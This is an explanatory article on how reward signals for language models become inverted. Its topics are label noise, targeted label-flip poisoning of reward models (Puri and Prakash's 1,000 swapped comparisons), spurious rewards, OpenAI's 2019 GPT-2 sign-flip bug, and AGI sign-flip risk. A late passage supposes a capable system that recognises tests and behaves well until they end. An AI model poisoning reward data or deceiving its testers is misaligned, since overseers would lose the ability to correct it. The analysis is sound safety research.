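Chowdhury and colleagues designed their correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it works for reward models too. Let L be the loss for a comparison as recorded and L′ the loss for the same comparison with its label swapped. They replace L with

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

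Averaged over random swaps, the corrected loss equals the loss the correct labels would have produced. In effect, the correction converts the recorded rate q into (q − e)/(1 − 2e), where e is the probability that a label is swapped. At e = 0.2, a recorded 0.74 becomes the original 0.9.

The correction requires a value for e. In their theory, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows e and that it is below one half. In practice, they try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. If the true rate is 0.7 and a developer assumes 0.2, the formula turns the recorded 0.34 into 0.23, which makes the inversion worse.

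Other methods are also limited to swap rates below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) changes the shape of the loss so that random swaps at any rate below one half do not alter which reward function fits best. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons that look unreliable. In simulations, the relative error of its estimates rose from 0.285 when 20% of labels were swapped to 0.612 at 40%.

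*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents a method for limiting the damage from an attacker who can swap a fixed number of labels and chooses the most harmful ones rather than swapping at random. The method's guarantees cover log-linear models, a simplified class.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. If that is right, random mistakes alone will rarely invert a reward model. Concentrated mistakes could invert one even at the same average error rate.

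### Inversions in a slice of the data

Suppose one contractor labels all the prompts in Portuguese, which make up 5% of a dataset, and its staff misread the form and swap 80% of their labels. Everyone else swaps 5%. The share of correct labels is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9125

so more than 91% of the labels are right. But on the Portuguese prompts, a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a reward model that fits those prompts will prefer the worse response.

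Correcting for the average swap rate of 8.75% would turn that 0.26 into 0.21. An auditor who rechecked 200 random labels would find about 18 mistakes and conclude that the data were fairly clean. Only about ten of the 200 labels would be Portuguese, but about eight of those would be wrong, so she could find the fault by sorting the same sample by language.

A reward model can learn such an exception only if it can distinguish the slice from the rest of the data. If the same contractor's mistakes were scattered over all languages and topics, the model would be trained on one average swap rate, and a true preference probability of 0.9 would appear as 0.83 everywhere.

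The total number of wrong labels therefore poorly predicts whether a learned reward will invert. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen, yet the reward still improved with more comparisons along the same kind of curve. The experiment drew those labels from the Bradley-Terry model, where most disagreements occur between responses of nearly equal quality and the better response is always more likely to win. The Portuguese example has about a quarter as many wrong labels, but the reward is inverted on one slice.

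Puri and Prakash showed that a reward model can acquire a large inversion that barely changes its score on a standard benchmark. They took two strong public reward models, each trained on 26 million comparisons, and trained each further on 1,000 comparisons of medical or financial advice in which they had labelled the harmful response as better. They tested the models on 799 new comparisons from eight areas of advice, written by a different language model.

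| Version of the Llama-based reward model | Prefers harmful advice | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 83.8 |
| After swapped medical labels | 87.6% | 78.5 |
| After swapped financial labels | 97.6% | 79.0 |

Both inverted versions still scored higher on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, than the unmodified Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. A developer choosing among these three by overall score would have picked an inverted one. The inverted versions' safety scores fell more than their overall scores, by 11.0 points for the medical version and 6.6 for the financial one, but remained above 85.

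As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical comparisons where both responses were sound and the label favoured the politer one. This copy preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test comparisons, so the further training alone did not cause the inversion.

The inversion was partial. On comparisons built from broad, open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medical version preferred the harmful response 17% of the time and the financial version 37%. Their mathematics scores fell by only a few points. The final layer's weights hardly changed, but the activations for harmful advice moved closer to the direction that layer rewards.

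These 1,000 comparisons were also used last in training, without other data mixed in, so the experiment does not show that the same number mixed into 26 million would have any effect. The result applies more directly to a company that downloads a public reward model and adapts it with a small dataset of its own.

### A corrupted reward channel

Labels are only one place where feedback can go wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that never sees the true reward R(s) of a state s, which lies between 0 and 1. It sees an observed reward

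C_s(R(s))

where the corruption function C may distort the reward differently in each state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would have collected. One theorem shows that if the agent cannot rule out any reward function or any corruption function, then whatever policy it follows, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

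The proof uses a negated pair. For any R and C, define

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The observed reward is then C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)). The agent receives the same feedback whether the true reward is R(s) or 1 − R(s), so it behaves identically in both worlds.

Suppose the robot has ten minutes to divide between the shower and the kitchen. In one world, a minute in the shower is worth 1 and a minute in the kitchen is worth 0. In the other world, these values are reversed. If the robot spends x minutes in the shower, its regret is 10 − x in the first world and x in the second, so the larger of the two is always at least 5. Dividing the time equally gives a regret of 5 in both worlds, while spending all of it in one room gives a regret of 10 in one of them.

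Everitt and colleagues find this result unsurprising, because allowing every possible corruption leaves no connection between the observed and the true reward. Random label swaps are a much narrower kind of corruption. Assuming that fewer than half of the labels are wrong is enough to determine the sign for the whole dataset. But when the corruption can differ from state to state, an assumption about one state can't be used to infer anything about another.

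The paper therefore adds assumptions, such as that the designers have made some states safe from corruption and that only a limited number of others can be corrupt. Even then, an agent that reasons about corruption may do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues favour methods that let the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from stories. A story in which people leave the shower to get on with their day could correct the robot's view of showers without relying on the broken sensor.

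### When rewarding wrong answers helped

A wrong reward does not always produce the opposite behaviour. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics with rewards that had little or no connection to the right answer, and some models improved anyway.

The experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Like vector-steered policy optimization, the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to each question. It then reinforces those with above-average rewards.

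The "incorrect" reward used only the training questions where the model's most common answer before training was wrong. During training, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched that wrong answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
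| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A revised abstract from February 2026 repeats the figures for correct answers and coin tosses. The others come from the version of June 2025.

General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when wrong answers were rewarded, while Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference between models to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code, which it wrote in 65% of its solutions although it could not run any. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random and incorrect rewards both raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more.

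Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. If the rule allows changes of up to 20%, the upper limit is 1.02. No probability can reach that, so only the lower limit takes effect, and on balance training makes likely tokens likelier. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the consistent gains disappeared.

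The paper offers two hypotheses for why incorrect rewards improved performance. One is that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward went to mostly sound reasoning. The other is that an answer could earn the reward only if the grading program could find and read it, which favoured orderly solutions. The habit of writing code cannot fully explain the improvement, because rewarding only wrong answers without Python raised the MATH-500 score just as much.

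### Were the gains real?

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, both rates were 0%. If Qwen had memorized many of the MATH-500 answers, training with almost any reward might only have made it recall them more often.

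The original results partly support this. Shao and colleagues found that the weak and wrong rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. This was clearly less than the change from correct rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a different objection. They compared the results of seven such papers with official or standardized scores and found that several papers, including this one, had reported starting scores that were too low, for example because the model did not put its answers in the expected format. Training that only taught the format would then look like an improvement in mathematics. Wu and colleagues likewise found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain disappeared when they measured it against the untrained model using its best prompt format.

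Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose a model in which wrong rewards can help even without contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also notes that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's own training data. This addresses the concern that the model had already seen the training questions, but the evidence from Wu and colleagues concerns the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that memorization explains the gains and identifies layers in Qwen that seem to trigger it. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it cannot establish on its own whether leakage explains the gains.

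Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to behaviour the models had already learned, and recommend testing new methods on several model families.

### One wrong answer or all of them

The dispute matters less for inversion than it might seem, because the "incorrect" reward was never the negative of the correct one. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the model's most common answer is 14:

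| Response | Correct reward | Reward for one wrong answer | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound working, answer 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One slip, answer 14 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A wild guess, answer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish with no answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The negated reward is 1 minus the correct reward, so optimizing it is equivalent to optimizing the correct reward with its sign flipped, and it rewards gibberish. The other two rewards penalize gibberish and wild guesses, so training on either can teach a model to write orderly solutions. If the model gives the correct answer, 12, in 30% of cases and 14 in 40%, the reward for 14 correlates at −0.53 with the correct reward, compared with −1 for the negated reward.

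On the training questions, rewarding 14 should still make the model answer 14 more often. The improvement appeared on other questions, where the model could use the same orderly working without the mistake. To predict the effect of a wrong reward, one therefore needs to know which habits the rewarded answers share, as well as whether they are right.

### Training on a negated reward

Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of wrong reward on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have memorized. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. When they rewarded a particular wrong answer, its performance stayed near the starting level or made small, unstable gains. With the negated reward, its performance collapsed quickly.

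Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a faulty checker has this effect. They describe the checker by a single number:

J = (share of correct answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

A perfect checker has J = 1 and an exactly negated one J = −1. If it gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e, then J = 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrank the lead in the comparisons. In their model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer to a given question changes at the rate

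dp/dt = −η · J · p²(1 − p)² / σ(p)

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether wrong answers die out or take over, and the amount of noise affects only how fast this happens.

A 2026 experiment tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while varying the checker's errors. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This is close to a test of a reversed reward, though the experiment mainly examines the crossing point at zero rather than exact negation.

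A checker can have a negative J even if most of its verdicts are right. Suppose only 10% of a model's programs are correct, and the checker accepts 20% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It gives the right verdict in 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 65% of cases, but J is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training makes the programs worse.

The formula also predicts that a negated checker will at first seem to have no effect on a good model. A model that is wrong 1% of the time gets worse more than 100 times as slowly as one that is wrong half the time, because it rarely writes a wrong answer for the checker to reward. A short trial run could end before accuracy fell noticeably. Once every answer is wrong, all answers earn the same reward and the model stops learning. A checker that gives only 1 or 0 therefore trains a model to be wrong but doesn't favor the worst answers, whereas a flipped reward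 model with a continuous scale, such as OpenAI's in 2019, does.

Real checkers seem to be on the safe side on average, with J above zero. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models with test suites that wrongly accepted some faulty programs, and faulty programs did not become more common. Yet in one run that looked harmless overall, nearly half of the wrongly given rewards went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a predictable set of tasks. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) gave checkers systematic errors instead of random ones. Training slowed down, stalled or collapsed depending on which answers the checker misjudged, and neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome well.

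## What happened when OpenAI's GPT-2 training flipped the sign?

In 2019, a bug caused researchers at OpenAI to train a language model on a reversed reward. The model learned to answer every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text, which the researchers had told labelers to treat as strongly negative. The same bug caused a second sign error, which seems to have kept the text readable.

### The sentiment task

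Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. They trained it further on a collection of books, then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) to continue with 24 more in a positive and happy tone. Freelance labelers working through the company Scale AI picked the happiest of four continuations, and the reward model learned from their choices.

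Under the instructions, labelers had to treat any continuation with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

This rule would have pushed the scores of explicit texts far down. Labelers could still pick a gloomy continuation if the other three were gloomier, but those who followed the rule would never pick an explicit one when they had a clean alternative. When a text is never picked, lowering its score always improves the reward model's fit slightly, so the comparisons set no lower limit on the score. It stays finite because training stops, in this case after one pass through the data.

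### The bug

A refactoring, which should reorganise code without changing its behaviour, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a model trained on a flipped reward normally writes nonsense, but this bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which normally discourages the model from drifting from the original model's output distribution. The model therefore learned to write negative text in natural language. It soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the excerpt. Ziegler and colleagues call this "maximally bad output".

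The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when the training had finished. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives almost the same account. Neither account includes the faulty code, the date of the run or any sample of its output.

Popular retellings fill these gaps. A user called Writer posted the script of a video about the incident on the Effective Altruism Forum, with several details that do not appear in OpenAI's account:

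| Detail in the script | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| One researcher made a typo before going home for the night | A refactoring introduced the bug; nothing on who did it or when |
| The change deleted a single minus sign (the script offers this only as plausible) | Nothing on what changed in the code |
| Labelers kept marking explicit texts down, and each judgement pushed the model further | Nothing on what labelers saw during this run |
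| OpenAI was trying to make GPT-2 act on human values | The task was to continue stories in a happy tone |

The third detail could be true. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues sent new samples to labelers throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of answers. If the faulty run worked this way, the answers would have taught the reward model to recognise the new explicit texts, and the reversed sign would have rewarded the language model for writing them. But the inversion did not need this feedback loop. For the sentiment task, a reward model trained once, on the original model's samples, worked about as well as one retrained throughout.

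The script also presents the incident as a failure to specify the goal correctly, but the instructions and the labelers' choices seem to have specified it well enough, since other runs produced the happy text the team wanted. The error was that the code flipped the sign, even though people knew which orientation was right.

### Why the text stayed fluent

The reward that training should have maximized has two parts:

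R = r − b · log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model would write it, and π is the probability that the model in training would write it. If training has made the continuation more likely, log(π/ρ) is positive and the penalty lowers the reward. The average of log(π/ρ) over the output of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that model has drifted from the original. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The KL coefficient b sets the size of the penalty.

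The labelers judged only the mood of a text, so the team relied on this penalty to keep the output coherent and on topic. When they trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best strategy is to put all the probability on whichever text scores highest, and that nothing in the objective preserves the original model's variety or fluency.

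With the penalty, the best strategy spreads its probability over many texts. As long as one text earns a higher R than another, the model gains by writing the first more often. But writing it more often raises its π and so lowers its R. The gains run out when every text earns the same R. Solving r − b · log(π/ρ) = constant for π gives

π ∝ ρ · exp(r/b)

so the ideal model multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the results to add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The original model supplies the starting beliefs about which texts are plausible, and the reward supplies the evidence.

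Suppose b = 0.5 and the model can write only three texts:

| Text | Original probability (ρ) | Score (r) | ρ · exp(r/b) | Trained on r | ρ · exp(−r/b) | Trained on −r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.90 | 1 | 6.65 | 98.7% | 0.12 | 2.9% |
| Neutral | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.3% | 0.09 | 2.1% |
| Offensive | 0.01 | −3 | 0.00002 | 0.0004% | 4.03 | 95.0% |

Reversing only r raises the offensive text from 1% of the output to 95%. The exponential may also explain why the model settled on explicit text rather than gloomy text. If we replace the neutral text with a gloomy one that scores −1, the gloomy text's reversed weight is 0.09 × exp(2) = 0.67. That is a sixth of the offensive text's weight, although the original model wrote the gloomy text nine times as often. The rule meant to prevent explicit text therefore led the reversed model to produce it most often.

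A string of gibberish might score 0 and be something the original model would write once in a billion attempts. With r reversed, its weight is 0.000000001, so it practically never appears. It would need a score of about −11 to be as likely as the offensive text. The penalty therefore keeps the output fluent whether or not r is reversed, unless the reward model gives gibberish extremely low scores.

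Real training only approximates this ideal. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained models and the optimum after two million continuations, the length of their main runs. Longer training largely closed the gap.

The penalty did little to limit which fluent texts the model could write. For the sentiment task, the team adjusted b during training to keep the KL near 10 nats. A model that writes only one category of text must have a KL of at least log(1/q), where q is the share of such texts in the original model's output. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, a KL of 10 nats is enough for a model to write only a kind of text that the original produced once in 22,000 attempts. If the faulty run had the same target, the penalty was loose enough for the model to turn every innocent excerpt into an explicit one.

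### Two flips, one reversed score

OpenAI's description is confusing at first, because flipping the score and the penalty once each would not have produced fluent text. Reversing every sign in R gives

−R = −r + b · log(π/ρ)

which pays the model for drifting. The best strategy is then to put all the probability on a single text, so that π = 1 and the model earns −r + b · log(1/ρ). In the example, this comes to −0.95 for the pleasant text, 1.20 for the neutral one, 5.30 for the offensive one and 10.36 for the gibberish. The gibberish wins because the original model was so unlikely to write it.

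Some strings are much less likely. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, and at least one must have a probability below 1 in 10¹¹². At b = 0.5, such a string would receive a bonus of about 129 for drift alone.

Training might not find the most extreme string. At the start, π equals ρ, so the second term is zero for every text. A text then gets a bonus for becoming more likely, so whichever text rises first tends to keep rising. The mechanism that adjusts b would make this worse. It raises b by up to 2% per update while the KL is above its target, which normally pulls the model back but pushes it further away when the sign is reversed. After 100 of the roughly 2,000 updates, b could be seven times its original size.

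The natural reading of the incident is therefore that the code reversed the penalty twice. One flip applied to the whole of R and a second applied to the penalty inside it:

−(r + b · log(π/ρ)) = −r − b · log(π/ρ)

The penalty is flipped twice, so it keeps its original sign and only r ends up reversed. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, if "the reward" means all of R, because reversing r alone leaves the text fluent. Writer explains the incident in the same way.

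With two places for a sign error, four outcomes are possible:

| Sign of the whole reward | Sign of the penalty inside it | What the code maximizes | Favoured text in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | r − b · log(π/ρ) | Pleasant |
| Correct | Flipped | r + b · log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| Flipped | Correct | −r + b · log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| Flipped | Flipped | −r − b · log(π/ρ) | Offensive |

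Either error alone is easy to notice because it produces gibberish. When both occur, the text is coherent but the score is still reversed. Coherent text suggests that the penalty has the right sign, but it is no evidence about the sign of r.

If two separate edits had caused the two flips, an engineer who corrected only one would have seen fluent text turn into gibberish. She might well have concluded that her correction was wrong and undone it.

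### What the released code can show

OpenAI released code for these experiments in September 2019. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces the stylistic experiments and documents the code. The code first computes a KL penalty for each token, then adds the reward model's score at the last token. The optimizer receives both in one list of numbers, so a minus sign in front of that list would reverse both. To complete the reconstruction, a second sign error where the code computes the penalty would cancel the first for the penalty, leaving only the score reversed.

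A single sign error elsewhere in the same code could also make the model write fluent offensive text. Before using the raw score, the program multiplies it by a number called the reward gain and adds a constant, so that scores on the original model's text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative gain would reverse r but leave the penalty unchanged. However, OpenAI stated that the bug also flipped the penalty's sign, so the double flip remains the better explanation. The released code doesn't show the program as it was during the faulty run, so it can't confirm which error occurred.

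*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt to adapt the released code to music between November 2019 and January 2020. The most frustrating problem was a rule that gives a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the expected place. The notation for the tunes does not need full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the model had nothing to learn from. If the bug in OpenAI's 2019 run also reversed this rule, a continuation without a full stop would have earned +1. The model's preference for explicit text would then suggest that explicit text scored well below −1 before the reversal.

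### Sign errors in the published formulas

Hugging Face published the formula for the KL penalty without its minus sign. In the worked example, one token's log probability is 0.6351 higher than under the original model, so the formula adds b × 0.6351 to the reward, which would reinforce drift from that model. The program evidently subtracts the term, because its learning curves closely match those of OpenAI's code.

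The loss formula that Ziegler and colleagues printed also lacks its minus sign. With four continuations and equal scores, it gives log(1/4) = −1.39, and minimizing it lowers the value without limit. The correct loss starts at 1.39 and cannot fall below 0, so anyone who saw a negative value could spot the missing sign at once. Swapping the preference labels would keep the loss at or above 0, so this check would miss that error.

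A programmer who copied both formulas as written would reverse both the score and the penalty, and her model would drift towards gibberish. If she then corrected only the penalty, the score would still be reversed, as it was in the 2019 failure.

Training code has since changed in ways that affect which signs are correct. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between putting the KL term in the reward and using it as a separate loss. Training maximizes a reward and minimizes a loss, so the penalty needs a minus sign in the reward and a plus sign in the loss. An engineer who moved the term from the reward to the loss but kept its minus sign would reward the model for drifting from the reference model.

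According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now mostly use a small fixed KL coefficient, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term. With a fixed coefficient, unusual drift can reveal an inverted score. In the three-text example, the model trained on r drifts by 0.07 nats and the one trained on −r drifts by 4.2. The 2019 mechanism would have removed this difference by adjusting b until the drift matched its target, although an unusually large b would then have been a clue.

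### What could have stopped the run

Anyone who knew that the task was to write happy text would have seen the problem by reading a handful of continuations partway through the training, even without knowing the code.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With such a mechanism, any of the labelers, who were reading samples while the researchers slept, could have halted the training.

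Letting labelers stop training works only if they see the model's output while it trains, but the same paper recommends a different arrangement. Continuous labeling had complicated the software and made label quality hard to control, so the team planned to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the language model trained. Labelers would then see a reversed model's output only after the run had ended.

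Asking for the best of four texts also gives labelers no way to report that all four are unacceptable. In an earlier version of the experiment, labelers gave ratings from 1 to 10, which could have shown a collapse in quality. But those ratings tended to drift as labelers got used to the changing samples, and the team switched to comparisons.

The runs with continuous labelling already produced the data needed for an automatic alarm. Some comparisons set two continuations from the original model against two from the model in training. When training works, the model in training wins more than half of these comparisons. If the score is reversed, its share of wins should fall towards zero. A model no worse than the original would have about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 independent comparisons in a row. OpenAI reported that labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model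 wrote a sample. A program could therefore have stopped the run overnight.

Running two tests before training would have caught the error even sooner. Both must check the final reward that the optimizer receives, because testing the reward model alone would miss a later sign flip. In the first test, the engineer leaves the model unchanged, so that log(π/ρ) is zero, and checks that a cheerful text gets a higher reward than an explicit one. In the second, she raises π for one text and checks that its reward falls. If the reconstruction is right, the 2019 code would have failed the first test and passed the second.

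## Could a powerful system be inverted unnoticed, and could its design limit the harm?

The flipped sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 training did no lasting harm. In 2020, users of online AI safety forums debated whether the same kind of bug could be disastrous in an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can). An AGI with a reversed objective might seek the outcomes people most want to avoid, some of which are worse than extinction, such as keeping people alive to hurt them. EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* defines this category, also known as hyperexistential catastrophes, as catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential and create negative value on an astronomical scale.

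### Four steps

A sign error leads to such an outcome only if four things happen. The objective flips, the system stays competent, nobody notices in time, and the reversed objective picks out something worse than ordinary failure. The overall probability is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P = P(flip) × P(competent) × P(unnoticed) × P(worse than extinction)

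Estimating the chance of a flip and the chance of missing it separately, then multiplying them, would be a mistake. Suppose nine teams in ten are careful, with a 1% chance of a flip and a 1% chance of missing it, while the tenth is careless, with a 50% chance of each. Averaged over all teams, each chance is 5.9%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.35%. The true chance of an unnoticed flip is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%, about seven times as high, because the teams more likely to make the mistake are also more likely to miss it.

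The first step, the sign flip itself, was the least controversial. Even one of the firmest sceptics expected developers to flip a reward's sign by accident again, though without much effect on the world. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that a computer can repair a corrupted one. This protects well against a cosmic ray that changes a stored sign, but not against a programmer who types the wrong sign, because the memory then preserves the mistake.

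### Would a reversed system still work?

Many sign errors break a system without inverting its objective. If a website ranks comments by upvotes minus downvotes, a bug that reverses the sort order puts the worst comments at the top. If the bug instead makes each upvote subtract a point, as a downvote does, comments with no votes rise to the top, which makes the ranking useless but doesn't invert it. A learning system could fail in a similar way. Developers often give such a system a bonus for trying new strategies, and if they reversed the sign of that bonus, the system might never try enough strategies to become capable of anything.

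The effect of a flip also depends on when it happens. A system that learns from a reversed signal from the start may not learn at all, which the sceptic reported having seen many times after making this mistake. If the flip comes later, the system already has skills and many connected goals, which the new signal would overwrite gradually. In the meantime, it might still act on its old goals, for example by alerting the programmers. A flip that also reversed how the system values its own plans and ideas would probably cripple it, because the system would avoid understanding any problem it needed to solve.

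Reversing a trained model's preferences is also different from training it on a reversed reward. Suppose a model can write a million replies and gives ten good ones a 9% chance each, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the rest. Inverting those preferences would favour the other 999,990 replies about equally, and most of them would be nonsense. Finding the few harmful ones takes a search, which training on a reversed reward provides.

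The GPT-2 run is evidence against the idea that reversed systems always fail, since the model kept writing fluently. It had learned to write before it was trained on the reward, so the argument that reversed systems would fail to learn from scratch did not apply. The sceptic conceded that the bug seemed possible if developers gave a goal to a system that already knew a great deal and took the goal literally, but doubted that anyone would build AGI that way. Training a language model first on text and then on a reward is partly like this, although the reward changes the model's behaviour gradually instead of giving it a goal to read.

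### Would anyone notice?

A reversed objective should be easier to spot than most bugs, because the system does the opposite of what its developers wanted. The sceptics argued that a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working or make it misbehave so obviously that nobody would deploy it. They also thought developers would have time to switch it off before it learned to resist.

Others doubted that anyone would be watching the system during training. Computing time is expensive, so companies let training run overnight, and OpenAI's researchers were asleep during their faulty run. The faster a system learns, the more a few unattended hours matter. The sceptics replied that people would monitor a project as important as AGI around the clock.

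A capable system might also recognize a test and behave well until it ended, because the testers would otherwise correct its objective. This would require the flip to come after the system had learned to deceive, so tests should still reveal an earlier flip. If a late flip is possible, a pass is evidence that the sign is correct only if a reversed system would have failed, and a system that would pass with either sign is cause for alarm.

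A flip after deployment is harder to guard against, because the tests the system passed were accurate at the time. Suppose a shop's recommendation program keeps learning from a database in which 1 means a customer returned an item. A programmer redefines 1 to mean the customer kept it, and updates every program except that one. The recommender still avoids items it predicts will be marked 1, so it starts to suggest the items people are most likely to send back. A checksum, which detects altered data, would not catch the error, because every entry is valid.

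One reply was that nobody should connect an AGI's objective to a database that staff can edit, and that a team which has to change a running AGI is already in trouble. But engineers at large computing services also test carefully, and configuration mistakes and faulty updates still cause many failures there. If each safeguard fails occasionally, they will sometimes all fail at once.

### How likely did participants think it was?

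Two participants in the debate guessed at probabilities, but nobody calculated one. The sceptic put the chance that a system starting with no knowledge and trained on the negated objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. Before hearing the sceptic's argument, another participant would have put the chance of a hyperexistential catastrophe from such a bug at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but afterwards lowered that estimate tenfold.

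These numbers estimate different things. The first assumes the flip happens, covers one kind of system and concerns extinction. The second covers all four steps and a worse outcome. Neither is based on data about how often such bugs occur or go unnoticed.

The sceptic had stopped at one in a million mainly because they distrusted very small probabilities, and saw no reason to act on a number chosen that way. A third participant thought that one in a million had a firmer basis, because the bug had already happened once at a major AI company and greater care might reduce the chance only tenfold. An extra hour spent reading the code might have prevented the bug, so the remedy looked easy. The sceptic answered that the hard part would be persuading the people who write the code, who might dismiss AI safety altogether if warned about fates worse than death. *Many kinds of work one could do to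 make AI go better* includes preventing "sign flip and other near misses".

### Separation from hyperexistential risk

A developer who can't rule out a flip can try to limit the harm it would do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a principle for this in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The principle is that an AGI's design should be far from any design whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Two designs are close if a small change, such as one wrong sign, turns one into the other.

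Let V be a function that scores every outcome exactly according to human values. A system that maximizes V has to represent all of V, including its lowest point, and a single minus sign would make it maximize −V. A drug-discovery company showed how small a change can separate two such objectives when it deliberately reversed its software's penalty on toxicity and the software began to propose highly toxic compounds.

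Representing V is risky even without a bug. If the system gives in to threats, an extortionist can threaten to bring about whatever V ranks lowest, and so has a reason to prepare that outcome.

Yudkowsky does not think designers can keep the same distance from ordinary extinction, because any AGI strong enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. He compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17, which is very similar to one that gets −34. Engineers deal with that similarity by preventing the error.

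He thinks fates worse than death are easier to avoid because they are narrow targets. Most simple goals would lead a system to kill people as a side effect, and only a goal that singled out very bad outcomes would lead it to keep them alive to suffer. Arbital presents this as an impression and a hope. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* (FAI stands for "friendly AI") argues that an AI whose design is close to a friendly AI's could also produce terrible outcomes, even without a reversed sign. One of its examples is an AI that cuts people's brains apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of each hemisphere. If that is right, a slightly mistaken version of V could be dangerous too.

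### A decoy for a reversed system

Yudkowsky considers an apparently obvious patch:

U = V + W

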